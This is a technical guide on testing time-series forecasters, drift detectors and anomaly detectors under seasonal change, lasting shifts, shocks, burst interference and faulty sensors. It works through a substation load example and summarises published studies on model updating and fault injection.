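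Suppose the origin is midnight at the start of 1 October, a model forecasts load one hour ahead, and the utility takes two days to validate its load figures. The last usable example is then from 23:00 on 28 September, because the validated targets for later examples were not yet available at the origin. The gap between the last usable example and the origin is short for a load forecaster, but a model that predicts whether a disk will fail within three months needs a gap of at least three months.

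*Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends testing from many forecast origins, with test periods as long as the forecasts users need. The training data can grow with each step, or keep a fixed length and drop its oldest part. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners let it grow, especially when records are short. A fixed length makes sense if old data makes the model less accurate, so both are worth trying.

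With three years of records and at least one year for training, the substation has 24 monthly test periods. The tester should report all 24 errors, because an average can hide bad months. If the error is 0.4 MW in ten months of the year and 2.0 MW in the two coldest, the average is 0.67 MW, which would meet the 1 MW limit in the substation's contract even though the error in the two coldest months is twice that limit.

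Data from each test period can properly be used for training at later origins, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of it was used too early. Logging the latest time stamp used at each origin, including the time stamps of the targets, takes little effort and lets others check.

### Seasons, lasting changes and shocks

A slow-moving record can contain three kinds of change, and each needs its own test:

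| Change | Example | Data needed | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A season that returns | winter heating | several years that include the season | error in a season held out of training |
| A lasting change | new meter firmware | records from before and after it, or a planted change | error in each week after the change |
| A sudden shock | a lockdown | a past shock, or a planted one | worst error, time to recover, error when the shock ends |

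Suppose the substation's owner trains the forecaster on data from January to September and tests it on October. The model has then learned from only one January and has not been tested on a January at all. Holding back random January days for testing would not help much, because they belong to the same winter as the days around them. If the temperature never fell below −2 °C that month, neither the training data nor the test data would contain any information about a morning at −10 °C.

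A full year is still too short. Suppose the evening load averaged 40 MW in January and 44 MW in December. Perhaps December is always 4 MW higher, or perhaps the load grew by 4 MW in between. Both explanations fit the record, but they imply about 40 MW and 44 MW for the next January. In general, one might write:

monthly load = seasonal value for that month + growth rate × months elapsed

With one year of data, twelve monthly averages have to determine twelve seasonal values and a growth rate, so any growth rate will fit perfectly. A second January provides an estimate of growth, although a cold month could be mistaken for growth. The tester needs three winters of data to hold one back and still have two to learn from. The forecaster's input includes the last hour's load, so it would partly correct an error in the overall level, but it could still misjudge how fast the load climbs on a winter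 evening.

The wireless measurements of Tziouvaras and colleagues have the same limitation. They cover only one winter and one spring, so they cannot show whether the signal recovers when the leaves fall. Tziouvaras and colleagues also describe LEAF, a study of several hundred mobile base stations, which confirmed that drift occurs in cellular networks. LEAF identifies the features and time intervals that contribute most to the drift, then retrains the model after removing some old data and repeating some of the rest.

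For lasting changes, the tester should split the data at the date of the change rather than by calendar period. If a meter manufacturer changes how its firmware averages readings, the tester trains the model on data from before the update and scores it on each week after. A staged update helps rule out the season as the cause of a change in the scores. If technicians update 20 of the substation's meters in March and the other 20 in June, both groups have the same spring weather, but only the first has the new firmware during those months.

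Shocks are so rare that most records don't contain a suitable one, but the lockdowns of 2020 are well documented. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report that the type of model France's main electricity provider relied on usually had an average error of about 1 percent of the load. The error rose to about 5 percent in the first weeks of lockdown, when weekday consumption came to resemble a Saturday's, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

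The researchers trained their models on data from 2012 to August 2019 and scored three later periods separately: the months before lockdown, its first month, and the period from 16 April to 7 June. Scoring the periods separately shows whether a method that adapts quickly to a shock is also worse in normal times. One method, a Kalman filter, gave each part of the original model (the effect of temperature, the time of year, and so on) a weight and revised the weights after each forecast error. Another continued training the original model on recent data. The adapted models came close to their pre-pandemic accuracy.

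Two features of this test would be hard to reproduce in live use. The researchers used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which removes one source of error. In some versions they also told the Kalman filter when lockdown began, so that its weights could change sharply on that date. Lockdown dates are public, but the substation's owner may not know when a large factory closes, so the owner should also test an adaptive model without telling it when the change happened.

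Hindsight also affects the choice of inputs. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) corrected day-ahead forecasts with data on people's movements, using a regression fitted to the original model's errors. The correction is sensible, but a load forecaster in February 2020 probably did not have that data feed ready. A fair test of preparedness uses only inputs and procedures that existed before the shock.

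### Testing the updating rule

Operators rarely leave a model unchanged for years, so a test of one fixed model may describe something that will never be in service. The tester should instead test the model together with its updating rule, meaning the procedure that decides when the model changes and which data it learns from. There are five common types:

- **No update:** the operators train the model once.
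- **Scheduled retraining:** they retrain it every day, month or year.
- **Triggered retraining:** they retrain it when a drift detector, a program that looks for changes in the data or in the model's errors, raises an alarm.
- **Ensemble:** they train a small model on each period and combine the predictions of several.
- **Online learning:** the model adjusts itself a little with each new example or batch.

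Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, compared all five on three datasets from large computing systems. They divided 627,000 Google computing jobs into 28 one-day periods and predicted from each job's first five minutes whether it would fail. They divided 41 million disk records from the storage company Backblaze into 36 one-month periods and predicted errors on each disk in the following week. The third dataset, from Alibaba, had eight one-week periods of computing jobs. They trained on the first half of each dataset, then moved forward one period at a time. Retraining always used the most recent data, covering as many periods as that first half.

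They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The numbers in brackets are how often each model was retrained:

| Data and model | No update | Every period | On an alarm | Weighted ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, random forest | 0.96 | 0.97 (13) | 0.97 (3) | 0.96 |
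| Google, single decision tree | 0.86 | 0.88 (13) | 0.87 (3) | 0.93 |
| Backblaze, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.86 (17) | 0.85 (5) | 0.86 |
| Backblaze, random forest | 0.86 | 0.90 (17) | 0.90 (3) | 0.88 |
| Alibaba, boosted trees | 0.67 | 0.72 (3) | 0.70 (1) | 0.81 |

The benefit of updating depended heavily on the model. On the Backblaze data, logistic regression gained 0.17 from monthly retraining and a random forest gained 0.04. Three well-timed retrainings improved the random forest as much as 17 scheduled ones. The alarms in the table came from a detector called DDM. With another detector, PERM, the same random forest was retrained only once and did no better than with no update.

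Online learning had the best score of all on Backblaze, 0.91, but reached only 0.89 on Google and 0.64 on Alibaba. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because Backblaze's failure rate changed gradually, while the rates in the other two datasets changed abruptly from one period to the next. Google's daily failure rate ranged from 0.5 to 3 percent, and neighbouring days sometimes differed more than distant ones. A tester should therefore not assume that a model's performance declines steadily, or that the newest data is always the best guide to future failures.

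Two details limit what a substation owner can conclude from these results. A 28-day record is too short to test seasonal effects, and the Backblaze record contains each calendar month only three times. The published algorithm also tests each model on the month immediately after its training data, apparently without a gap. The label on a disk record from 31 March depends on the first week of April, so some training labels probably used data from the test month. This may slightly inflate the measured performance of every rule that retrains.

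Updating a model also takes time. On the Backblaze data, the online learner with the best score took about 63,000 seconds to make its predictions, compared with less than 360 for ordinary models. The researchers put the average cost of scheduled retraining on the Google data at $8,069, but they multiplied seconds of computing by an hourly price, and the correct figure is about $2.24. Checking and deploying the new model usually costs more than the computing. Energy use may also matter at scale. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, found that triggered retraining used up to 40 percent less energy than a fixed schedule if the detector was reliable, and that training on recent data alone saved up to 25 percent.

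Discarding old data is a drawback when seasons recur, because a forecaster trained on the latest six months enters December having learned only from summer and autumn. One remedy is to keep old models and choose among them. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same three datasets in *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* and found that some selection methods could beat periodic retraining, though none matched a hypothetical perfect selector. The better methods tended to pick models trained close in time to the new data. That may not be the right rule for a grid, where last winter's model may suit this winter better than last month's.

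A model's output can also be corrected without retraining the model. In *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026) adjusted each forecast of mobile traffic in Milan using the latest error, the accumulated error and the change in error. On test data with injected drift, the correction reduced the average error by up to 30 percent. However, it needs a measured value after every ten-minute step and assumes that this value is right. If a meter sticks, the correction will pull the forecast towards the stuck reading.

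Retraining has a similar weakness when a fault lasts for weeks, as the substation's wrong scale settings did. A tester can plant such a fault in the training data, run the updating rule, and measure the model's error after the meter has been repaired. A rule that performs very well on clean historical data may produce a model that is still wrong months after the repair.

### Schedule or alarm: a bank's capacity forecasts

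*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested triggered retraining at the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts the processor and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead. The data covered eight machines, with two series each, from February to November 2023. Each model trained on eight weeks of hourly averages, and the researchers used another two weeks to choose its settings. They compared retraining every month with retraining at the end of any week in which a detector called FEDD raised an alarm.

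FEDD calculates eight statistics, such as the variance and the correlation between successive values, for the latest two weeks and for an eight-week reference period. It raises an alarm when the two sets differ enough. It needs no information about the model's errors.

The alarms cut the number of retrainings by 50 to 67 percent. Compared with monthly retraining, the error was lower for seven of the 16 series, equal for one and higher for eight. Most differences were small, but on one server, Machine 3, the error was 5.7 percent higher for processor use and 19.2 percent higher for memory.

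Machine 3 had short, sudden and frequent changes. After an alarm, FEDD stops looking for drift until it has collected a new reference period, and it raised no alarm for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, even though the processor data changed markedly. The model had been retrained just before those six weeks, but so soon after a change that it had little new data to learn from. A quick alarm may therefore not be enough. If operators retrain a model on the latest 90 days of data a week after a lasting change, only 8 percent of the training data comes from the new conditions.

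Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues propose monthly retraining for machines like this one and triggered retraining for the rest. That seems reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Cutting retraining by 50 to 67 percent over a few months probably means retraining two or three times instead of about six, and one retraining on a lucky date could change the result. The data also doesn't cover any season twice, so it can't show whether FEDD would raise an alarm every autumn.

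### Testing the drift detector

A drift detector is a model that can also fail, so it needs its own test on at least two years of records. The tester first runs it on a period with ordinary seasons but no known lasting change and counts the alarms. A common detector, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two sets of readings and raises an alarm if chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than 5 percent of the time. If the substation applied it every week to each of its 40 circuits, chance alone would produce about 104 alarms a year.

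The real number would be far higher. With a week of one-minute readings on each side (10,080 per circuit), the test raises an alarm when the two cumulative distributions differ by as little as 1.9 percentage points, which any change in the weather can cause. The test also assumes that readings are independent, although load is nearly the same from one minute to the next. One solution is to compare each week with the same week in earlier years. Another is to look at the forecaster's errors, which vary less with the season if the model has learned the seasonal pattern properly.

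DDM, the detector in the table above, uses errors. It keeps a record of the lowest error rate p so far and its standard deviation s, where s = √(p(1 − p)/n) for n predictions, and raises an alarm when:

current p + current s ≥ lowest p + 3 × lowest s

If the lowest error rate was 5 percent, DDM raises an alarm at about 6.3 percent when each period has 1,000 predictions, but at 5.2 percent when each has 40,000. An increase that small might not matter. A detector tuned on one small site can therefore raise many more alarms across a whole network.

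The next test measures how long a detector takes to detect a lasting change. The tester adds a change to the records, such as an extra 3 MW of load every weekday evening, and counts the days until the alarm. The tester should repeat this with many start dates, because a detector might detect the change immediately in a steady May but take weeks in a stormy November. The count should continue until the updated model's error returns to normal, since an alarm alone does not improve any forecast. Gaps are also worth adding to the data. FEDD cannot handle missing values, so the team at ING joined the readings on either side of each gap, and they warn that many gaps could distort the series enough to cause a false alarm.

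Some changes make a model's predictions worse without changing the distribution of its inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Ericsson, with a month of data from routers at hundreds of sites. The model predicted whether a network would be congested in the next hour. Two equipment upgrades changed how packet delay and stability related to congestion, but the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. A detector that looks only at inputs cannot find such a change, however sensitive it is.

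The researchers compared three detectors that use at least some true labels. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of real changes that the detector found:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Data that needed labels | Accuracy of the updated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page–Hinkley test | 100% | 50% | 100% | 97.88% |
| ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% | 94.60% |
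| CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 96.76% |

CDSeer, the researchers' own method, trains a second model on a few freshly labelled examples and raises an alarm when that model disagrees with the live one too often. Needing few labels is an advantage when an engineer has to label each example by hand. In load forecasting, a meter supplies the labels, so the Page–Hinkley test, which needs a label for every example, would be more practical.

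The data contain only two upgrades, so a recall of 50 percent means finding one of them. Accuracy is even less informative because congestion made up less than 4.1 percent of the examples. A model that never predicted congestion would be at least 95.9 percent accurate, better than the model that ECHO updated. For three public datasets without known changes, Pham and colleagues treated the Page–Hinkley test's alarms as the truth, so the scores on those datasets measure agreement between detectors.

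A change of this type is easy to plant in artificial data. In one of the study's datasets, the right answer was "yes" if two random inputs added up to at least 8, and the researchers later changed the limit to 9 and then to 7. A similar change could occur at the substation if a cold store moved its 4 MW of cooling from the afternoon to the night. The circuit would still carry the 4 MW for the same number of hours a day, so a daily histogram of its readings would look the same, but a forecaster that had learned the old timetable would be wrong every afternoon and every night. Tracking the average reading for each hour would reveal this change, but no similar check would have worked for the router upgrades without labels.

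### When alarm thresholds stop fitting

Many anomaly detectors calculate a score for each moment and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold comes from past data, so it can go out of date even if the model's scores still separate faults from normal operation. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) set one detector's threshold at the highest score in the training data after removing the known anomalies. If that data came from a summer, scores on ordinary winter days may exceed the threshold.

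Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, tested how well thresholds carry over to later data. On four collections of cloud telemetry, they compared four neural networks and Isolation Forest, an older method that looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest. They used the first 70 percent of each series for training and setting the threshold, and the last 30 percent for testing. The score rewards early detection and penalizes false alarms. A perfect detector gets 100, one that never raises an alarm gets 0, and one with too many false alarms gets a negative score.

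Two files from the Exathlon collection show how much the result depends on the data. Both record 2,283 metrics from a data-processing program in which researchers deliberately caused faults. The same type of neural network scored 94.77 on one file and −158.57 on the other, although it detected real faults in the second. Islam and Miranskyy calculated how far the metrics at each moment were from the training-data average. The distances stayed similar after the split in the first file, but in the second they kept growing even when nothing was wrong, so normal operation set off repeated alarms.

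The researchers' scoring method allowed for some drift by comparing the recent average error with a longer moving average, but this was not enough for the second file. Isolation Forest avoided the worst scores on this type of data, partly by raising fewer alarms.

No method scored above zero on the fourth collection, 4.5 months of telemetry from IBM's cloud service. A score of zero can mean that there were no faults to find, that the detector missed them all, or that it raised no alarms while its competitors raised false ones. A test report should therefore give the number of real faults, detections and false alarms alongside any combined score.

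The substation might have a detector that flags a possible fault whenever the measured load exceeds the forecast by more than 3 MW. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 MW, ordinary variation will trigger the detector in about 12 hours a year. If new heat pumps then add 2 MW that the forecast leaves out, the threshold will be one standard deviation above the average error, and the detector will be triggered in about 1,390 hours a year, or nearly four hours a day.

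Recalculating the threshold from recent errors would raise it to 5 MW and bring the false alarms back to 12 a year. It would do the same if a meter had started to read 2 MW too high, and the fault would then be treated as normal operation. The tester should insert both a real rise of 2 MW and a false one into the data, and check that the recalibration rule accepts only the real one. For the substation, the rule would have to compare the readings with the transformer meter before changing any threshold.

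## Simulating bursts of interference and faulty sensors

Independent, zero-centred noise, the usual shortcut in the laboratory, is a weak test of any model that averages its inputs, because averaging reduces the noise. If the noise on each reading has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For one of the substation's circuits, a standard deviation of 0.3 MW on each reading falls to 0.04 MW in the average of an hour's 60 readings.

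Interference often comes in bursts, and averaging reduces the error from a burst much less than it reduces independent noise. Suppose a badly shielded motor near a meter's signal cable adds 1 MW to the readings for 20 minutes. At the end of the burst, the average over the past hour is 0.33 MW too high, and the average over the past ten minutes is 1 MW too high. Taking readings more often would not help, because the extra readings would have the same error.

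### A two-state model of bursts

The Gilbert-Elliott model, from the early 1960s, is a simple way to generate bursts. A channel is either in a good state or a bad one. Before each reading, a good channel turns bad with probability p and a bad channel recovers with probability r. In the simplest version, the bad state spoils every reading and the good state spoils none.

In the long run, the channel enters the bad state as often as it leaves it, so the good share times p equals the bad share times r. It follows that:

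bad share = p / (p + r)

average burst length = 1 / r

A tester who wants a bad share L and an average burst of B readings can turn this round:

r = 1 / B

p = L × r / (1 − L)

Suppose 5 percent of a circuit's one-minute readings are bad. The bad readings could be scattered independently, or they could come in bursts that average 20 minutes. In the burst case, the probability that a bad reading follows a good one is p = 0.0026, and the probability that a good reading follows a bad one is r = 0.05.

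| | Independent | Bursts averaging 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the last ten readings are all bad | 1 in 10 trillion | 3% |
| Chance that an hour has no bad readings | 5% | 81% |
| Average number of bad readings in an hour | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.7 | 8.6 |

The first row is 0.05¹⁰ for independent readings and 0.05 × 0.95⁹ for bursts, since a burst continues with probability 0.95 at each reading. The last row uses the variance formula that Haßlinger and Hohlfeld derived in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*. The independent test slightly damages almost every window, while the burst test leaves four in five windows untouched and can ruin the rest. A test report that gives only the 5 percent figure does not distinguish between the two tests.

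*L, Q, R, and T* (2021) shows this effect in four methods that measure packet loss from marks in passing traffic. At a fixed loss rate of 1 percent, longer bursts made three of the four less accurate. One of them counts marked packets in blocks, so it misses a burst that removes a whole block. A tester's loss log may undercount long bursts for a similar reason.

### Fitting p and r to a log

To fit the model, the tester marks each reading in a log as good or bad and counts the changes:

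p = good readings followed by a bad one / all good readings

r = bad readings followed by a good one / all bad readings

A week of one-minute readings from one circuit might contain 9,576 good readings and 504 bad ones, in 25 bursts. Then p is 25/9,576, or 0.0026, and r is 25/504, or 0.050. With only 25 bursts, the average length of 20 minutes has a standard error of about 4 minutes, so a longer log would give a more precise estimate.

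Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski (2019), in *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, used this method on two radio links. They sent a small packet every 100 milliseconds for several days and counted a packet as failed if it took more than 38.25 milliseconds to arrive.

| Link | p | r | Bad share | Average burst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTE | 0.018 | 0.258 | 6.5% | 3.9 packets |
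| Wi-Fi | 0.052 | 0.947 | 5.2% | 1.06 packets |

For the Wi-Fi link, p and r add up to almost 1, so a failure barely changes the chance that the next packet fails. Independent failures would simulate this link well. On the LTE link, a packet that followed a failure had a 74 percent chance of failing too. Burst length also depends heavily on the definition of "bad". When Nielsen and colleagues moved the LTE deadline from 38.25 to 38.7 milliseconds, the average burst fell from 3.9 packets to 2.7.

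The fitted values apply only to the log's interval between readings. *Exploiting the Path Propagation Time Differences in Multipath Transmission with FEC* (2009) notes that losses on the same network path are much burstier when packets are sent every 5 milliseconds than every 100 milliseconds, and therefore specifies burst length in seconds. If the substation's meters switched to ten-second readings and the tester kept r at 0.05, the simulated bursts would average 200 seconds instead of 20 minutes.

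Sometimes the bad state spoils only some readings. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld took half-hour recordings of Deutsche Telekom traffic and calculated which packets a slower link would have dropped. They then fitted models to how losses varied over short and long stretches of traffic. In one trace, the true loss rate was 0.7 percent, but the simplest model gave 0.95 percent. A version whose bad state lost only 44 percent of packets gave 0.77 percent. Fitting a model by counting transitions between states seemed to match burst lengths better. That method is probably preferable for testing a machine-learning model that repeats the last good value, while testing one that relies on hourly totals requires simulated losses with the right variation from hour to hour.

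The model also assumes that a burst is equally likely to end at every reading, however long it has lasted. Real bursts can be more regular. For *TelecomTS*, a dataset of measurements from a laboratory 5G network, Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues (2026) jammed the network for 2 seconds at a time, with 8 seconds of silence between bursts. At ten readings a second, each burst lasted 20 readings. A Gilbert-Elliott model with the same average burst length would make more than a third of its bursts longer than 20 readings. Drawing burst lengths directly from the log avoids this problem if the log contains enough bursts.

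### Impulsive noise and shared interference

Switching equipment, lightning and poor electrical contacts can cause impulsive noise, which consists of rare but very large errors. Its distribution is heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve with the same standard deviation. A simple way to simulate it is to draw most errors from a narrow bell curve and a few from a wide one.

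Suppose 99 percent of errors come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit and 1 percent come from a curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. The overall standard deviation is 1.41 units. About 32 readings in 10,000 will be wrong by more than 10 units, or 183 a day across the substation's 40 circuits. A single bell curve with the same overall standard deviation would practically never produce such an error. The tester can combine this mixture with the two-state model, using the narrow curve in the good state and the wide one in the bad state, so that large errors occur together.

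Large errors particularly harm estimators that minimise squared errors, because an error ten times the usual size counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. In a simulation of a 70-bus network, *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) found that corrupted readings pulled a least-squares estimate away from the true voltages at several buses. The study's neural network stayed accurate, but it has not been tested with several gross errors at once. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) minimises absolute errors instead, which limits the damage because an error ten times the usual size counts only as much as ten ordinary ones.

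Noise can be non-Gaussian without being impulsive. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) drew PMU magnitude errors from two bell curves centred on −0.4 and 0.6 percent. The least-squares estimator was considerably less accurate than with Gaussian noise, while the learned estimators were more robust. Almost none of these errors exceeds 1.4 percent, so the test provides little evidence about spikes. The errors also average 0.2 percent instead of zero, and this offset may explain part of the least-squares estimator's loss of accuracy.

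Interference can hit many sensors at once. If each of the 40 circuits is bad 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, ten or more will be bad in about one minute out of 48,000. If ten circuits share a radio channel and fail only when it does, all ten will be bad 5 percent of the time. The number of bad readings is the same on average, but the error in the total load can be much larger when circuits fail together. Ten independent errors of 0.5 MW each, with random signs, typically add up to about 1.6 MW, while ten errors in the same direction add up to 5 MW.

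To simulate both faults that affect several sensors at once and faults in single sensors, the tester generates one sequence of good and bad states for each shared component, such as a radio channel or power supply, and another for each sensor. A reading is bad if either sequence is bad at that moment. If the shared sequence is bad 4 percent of the time, each sensor's own sequence must be bad about 1 percent of the time for 5 percent of its readings to be bad.

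### Six ways a sensor can be wrong

In the formulas below, x is the true reading, z is the recorded one and t is the time since the fault began.

| Fault | Formula | Trace | Features it upsets most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset | z = x + b | a step, then the normal shape | averages, totals, distance from a limit |
| Slow drift | z = x + d × t | a gradual slope away from the truth | long-term trends, comparisons with last month |
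| Loss of gain | z = g × x, with g between 0 and 1 | smaller peaks and swings | ranges, ratios between channels |
| Spike | z = x + a, for one reading | a jump and an immediate return | maximum, variance, two successive differences |
| Clipping | z = U whenever x exceeds U | flat tops at one height | daily peaks, rate of rise near a peak |
| Stuck reading | z = the last value before the fault | a flat line | variance, differences, correlation with other channels |

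The harm from a stuck reading depends on when it starts. If a circuit's reading sticks at 1.0 MW at 4 a.m., it may be almost right until breakfast but 1.5 MW too low at the evening peak, so the tester should start the fault at many hours of the day. A stuck channel also has zero variance, so software that divides each window by its standard deviation may produce an error instead of a forecast.

A test of a drift detector or an updating rule has to add slow drift as a slope across weeks of recorded data. A meter that drifts by 0.02 MW a day is wrong by 0.6 MW after a month, but its error changes by less than 0.001 MW within any 60-minute window. For one forecast, the drift is therefore practically the same as a constant offset. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark paper from the group behind SensorFault-Bench, simulates what it calls "drift"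 this way, by adding a constant.

### Experiments with consecutive errors

Tests of grid estimators often use isolated errors. *Adaptive Robust Unscented Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation of Power System* (2025), for example, raises the power readings by 15 percent at one time step and lowers them by 15 percent at another, 20 steps later. A Kalman filter predicts the system's next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. One bad reading stands out against the prediction and soon passes, but a run of them can gradually pull the prediction away from the truth.

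Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Model-Aided Power System Dynamic State Estimation and Reconstruction*, tested runs of faulty readings on two simulated grids. The task was to estimate quantities inside a generator, such as its rotor angle, from PMU readings at its terminals. On the 39-bus grid, they gave one generator's readings an error that rose to 2 percent over two seconds (60 frames at 30 frames a second), along with strong noise. On the 140-bus grid, they added a constant 5 percent error for three seconds (90 frames).

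The Kalman filter's estimates followed both faults, with a ramp in one case and a step in the other, and returned quickly to the true values after the 5 percent error ended. The faults also affected a neural network without special training, and its estimate of the rotor angle was badly wrong on the larger grid. A version with a robust encoder (the part of the network that compresses the readings) stayed close to the truth. Pei and colleagues had trained it on small disturbances that a search program chose to cause the largest errors. The test faults came from a different source than these disturbances, which makes the result more convincing. But the comparison only plots one generator and one event on each grid, so it does not show how often the encoder would fail.

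The two-second ramp would also be a good test for cleaning software. It rises by only 0.03 percent per frame, too little to trigger a rule that detects sudden jumps. Moshtagh and colleagues' bad-data step checks each channel separately. On a channel that averages 161 kV, with bounds 2.4 kV either side, it would miss the first 1.5 seconds of the ramp. Comparing neighbouring channels might detect it sooner.

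Pei and colleagues also corrupted half of the compressed data on its way to the control centre. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, repaired enough of the data to keep the estimates close to the true values. In their summary results for the 39-bus grid, this repair step cut the average error from 8.3 to 2.5 percent but raised the computing time from 7 to 24 seconds for the same data.

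Windmann and colleagues' 2025 benchmark injected faults into 10 percent of the sensors in six industrial datasets on electricity use, transformers and water systems, and compared nine types of forecasting model. DLinear, a simple linear model, had the lowest error on clean test data, 0.26, but also the lowest robustness score, 0.28 on a scale where 1 means faults do no harm. An LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one reading to the next, had the highest robustness score, 0.64, but its error on clean data was 0.50.

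The LSTM is not necessarily the better choice for a system with many faults. The score measures each model against its own error on clean data, and the LSTM's error there was nearly twice DLinear's, so DLinear may still be more accurate when a fault is mild. The scores also varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the LSTM.

*TelecomTS* is one of the few public sources of real interference in radio networks. It contains about 50 minutes of jamming data, all recorded within three metres of the base station, where the signal is strongest. The published scores combine jamming with ten kinds of synthetic fault, so they do not separately measure how well any model detects the real bursts.

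### Interference or a real surge

A model that ignores every sudden change would do well in a burst test and be useless during a real surge. *TelecomTS* is helpful here because its normal traffic is full of surges, such as the bursts of data that a phone downloads while playing a video. Feng and colleagues gave various models 1,000 samples of 12.8 seconds each, of which 200 contained an anomaly. Their published precision and recall correspond roughly to these counts:

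| Model | Anomalies found, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 normal samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, an older language model | 200 | 800 |
| GPT-4.1, told that the data is naturally erratic | 122 | 582 |
| Toto, pretrained on data from computing systems | 150 | 138 |
| Mantis | 160 | 40 |
| Mantis without information on scale | 170 | 121 |

GPT-4.1 flagged every sample as anomalous, so it caught every real anomaly. When warned that the data was erratic, it flagged fewer samples, but only 17 percent of those were anomalies, slightly worse than picking samples at random. In one sample, every model raised a false alarm over a normal rise in transmitted bytes, regardless of the other channels.

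Mantis was the most precise, partly because it receives the average and standard deviation of each window of data as well as its shape. Without them, its false alarms tripled. Many other models rescale each window to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Like the rescaling in the utility trial, this hides both constant offsets and real changes in level. It also hides a loss of gain. Five other types of network all detected anomalies better when the researchers gave them each window's average and standard deviation.

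Other channels often provide the best evidence, as with the substation's transformer meter. Radio interference lowers the signal-to-noise ratio and raises the share of data blocks that arrive with errors. A surge in video traffic raises the byte count, but on an uncongested link with a good signal it need not raise the error rate. If the byte count rises tenfold while the packet count from a separate counter stays the same, the byte counter is probably faulty.

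A fair test therefore includes all three cases, with similar sizes and durations so the model cannot separate them by size alone. The tester first replays recorded surges unchanged, with their true targets, and checks that the forecast follows them. The tester then adds false surges in a single channel, which should barely move the forecast, and finally interference with matching changes in every channel it would affect. Scoring the peaks separately also helps. Forecasters in *TelecomTS* predicted quiet stretches well but missed the spikes, and the average error hid this because most of the data was quiet.

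### How fault injection goes wrong

Careless injection can produce values that no equipment would report. For example, doubling an error rate of 0.53 gives 1.06, but the share of failed blocks cannot exceed 1. Feng and colleagues capped such values, then added noise because the cap left unrealistically flat stretches. They usually set the cap below the theoretical maximum, since most systems fail before they reach it. Multiplying a quantity that is often zero by a growing factor makes the trace jump between zero and very large values, so they applied the growth to a smoothed trace and then added the original fluctuations back.

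A fault injected after normalisation may no longer be the fault its name suggests. The 2025 industrial benchmark standardises its data first, so that zero stands for a channel's average, and then simulates a dying signal by multiplying by a factor below 1. Take a circuit with an average of 1.5 MW and a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, and halve its gain:

| True load | Recorded load, gain halved before standardising | Recorded load, gain halved after standardising |
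| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 MW | 1.25 MW | 2.0 MW |
| 1.0 MW | 0.5 MW | 1.25 MW |

In the second row, the late injection makes a failing sensor read too high. Faults should be added to the raw data, before any cleaning, scaling or feature calculation, so that the test includes everything the live software would do to them.

Simulated faults can also corrupt the target. Suppose a tester adds 1 MW to one circuit's readings for an afternoon and then cuts the record into inputs and targets, using the sum of the circuits as the target. If the true load is a steady 50 MW, both the inputs and the target will be 51 MW. A model that follows the faulty meter will have an error of zero, even though its forecast is 1 MW too high. The tester can prevent this by calculating the targets from an untouched copy of the data.

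Using the same fault generator for training and testing makes a model look more robust than it is. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* describes preparing a complete dataset with artificial noise and outliers, then splitting it into training and test sets. Good results on such data show that the estimator can handle outliers of that kind, but are weak evidence that it can handle a drifting meter, or even outliers with a different size and spacing. A stricter test keeps some types of fault out of training and includes recorded faults where they exist.

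Software can implement a correct test design wrongly. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, checked a network emulator used in a study for 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards. One setting was meant to produce 1 percent loss in bursts, but the software used the 1 percent as p and another setting, 35 percent, as r. The long-run loss rate, p/(p + r), was therefore 0.01/0.36, or 2.8 percent. To produce 1 percent loss, p should have been 0.35 percent.

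A second setting was meant to make random losses cluster by mixing each random number with the previous one and dropping a packet when the result was low enough. Mixing makes very low numbers rare, so the losses almost disappeared. With the loss rate set to 0.1 percent and the correlation to 25 percent, Bouazizi found no losses in 10 million simulated draws, compared with 10,074 when the correlation was zero. A tester can catch both errors by measuring the share of bad readings and the burst lengths in the data that reaches the model.

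## Testing missing data and partly working systems

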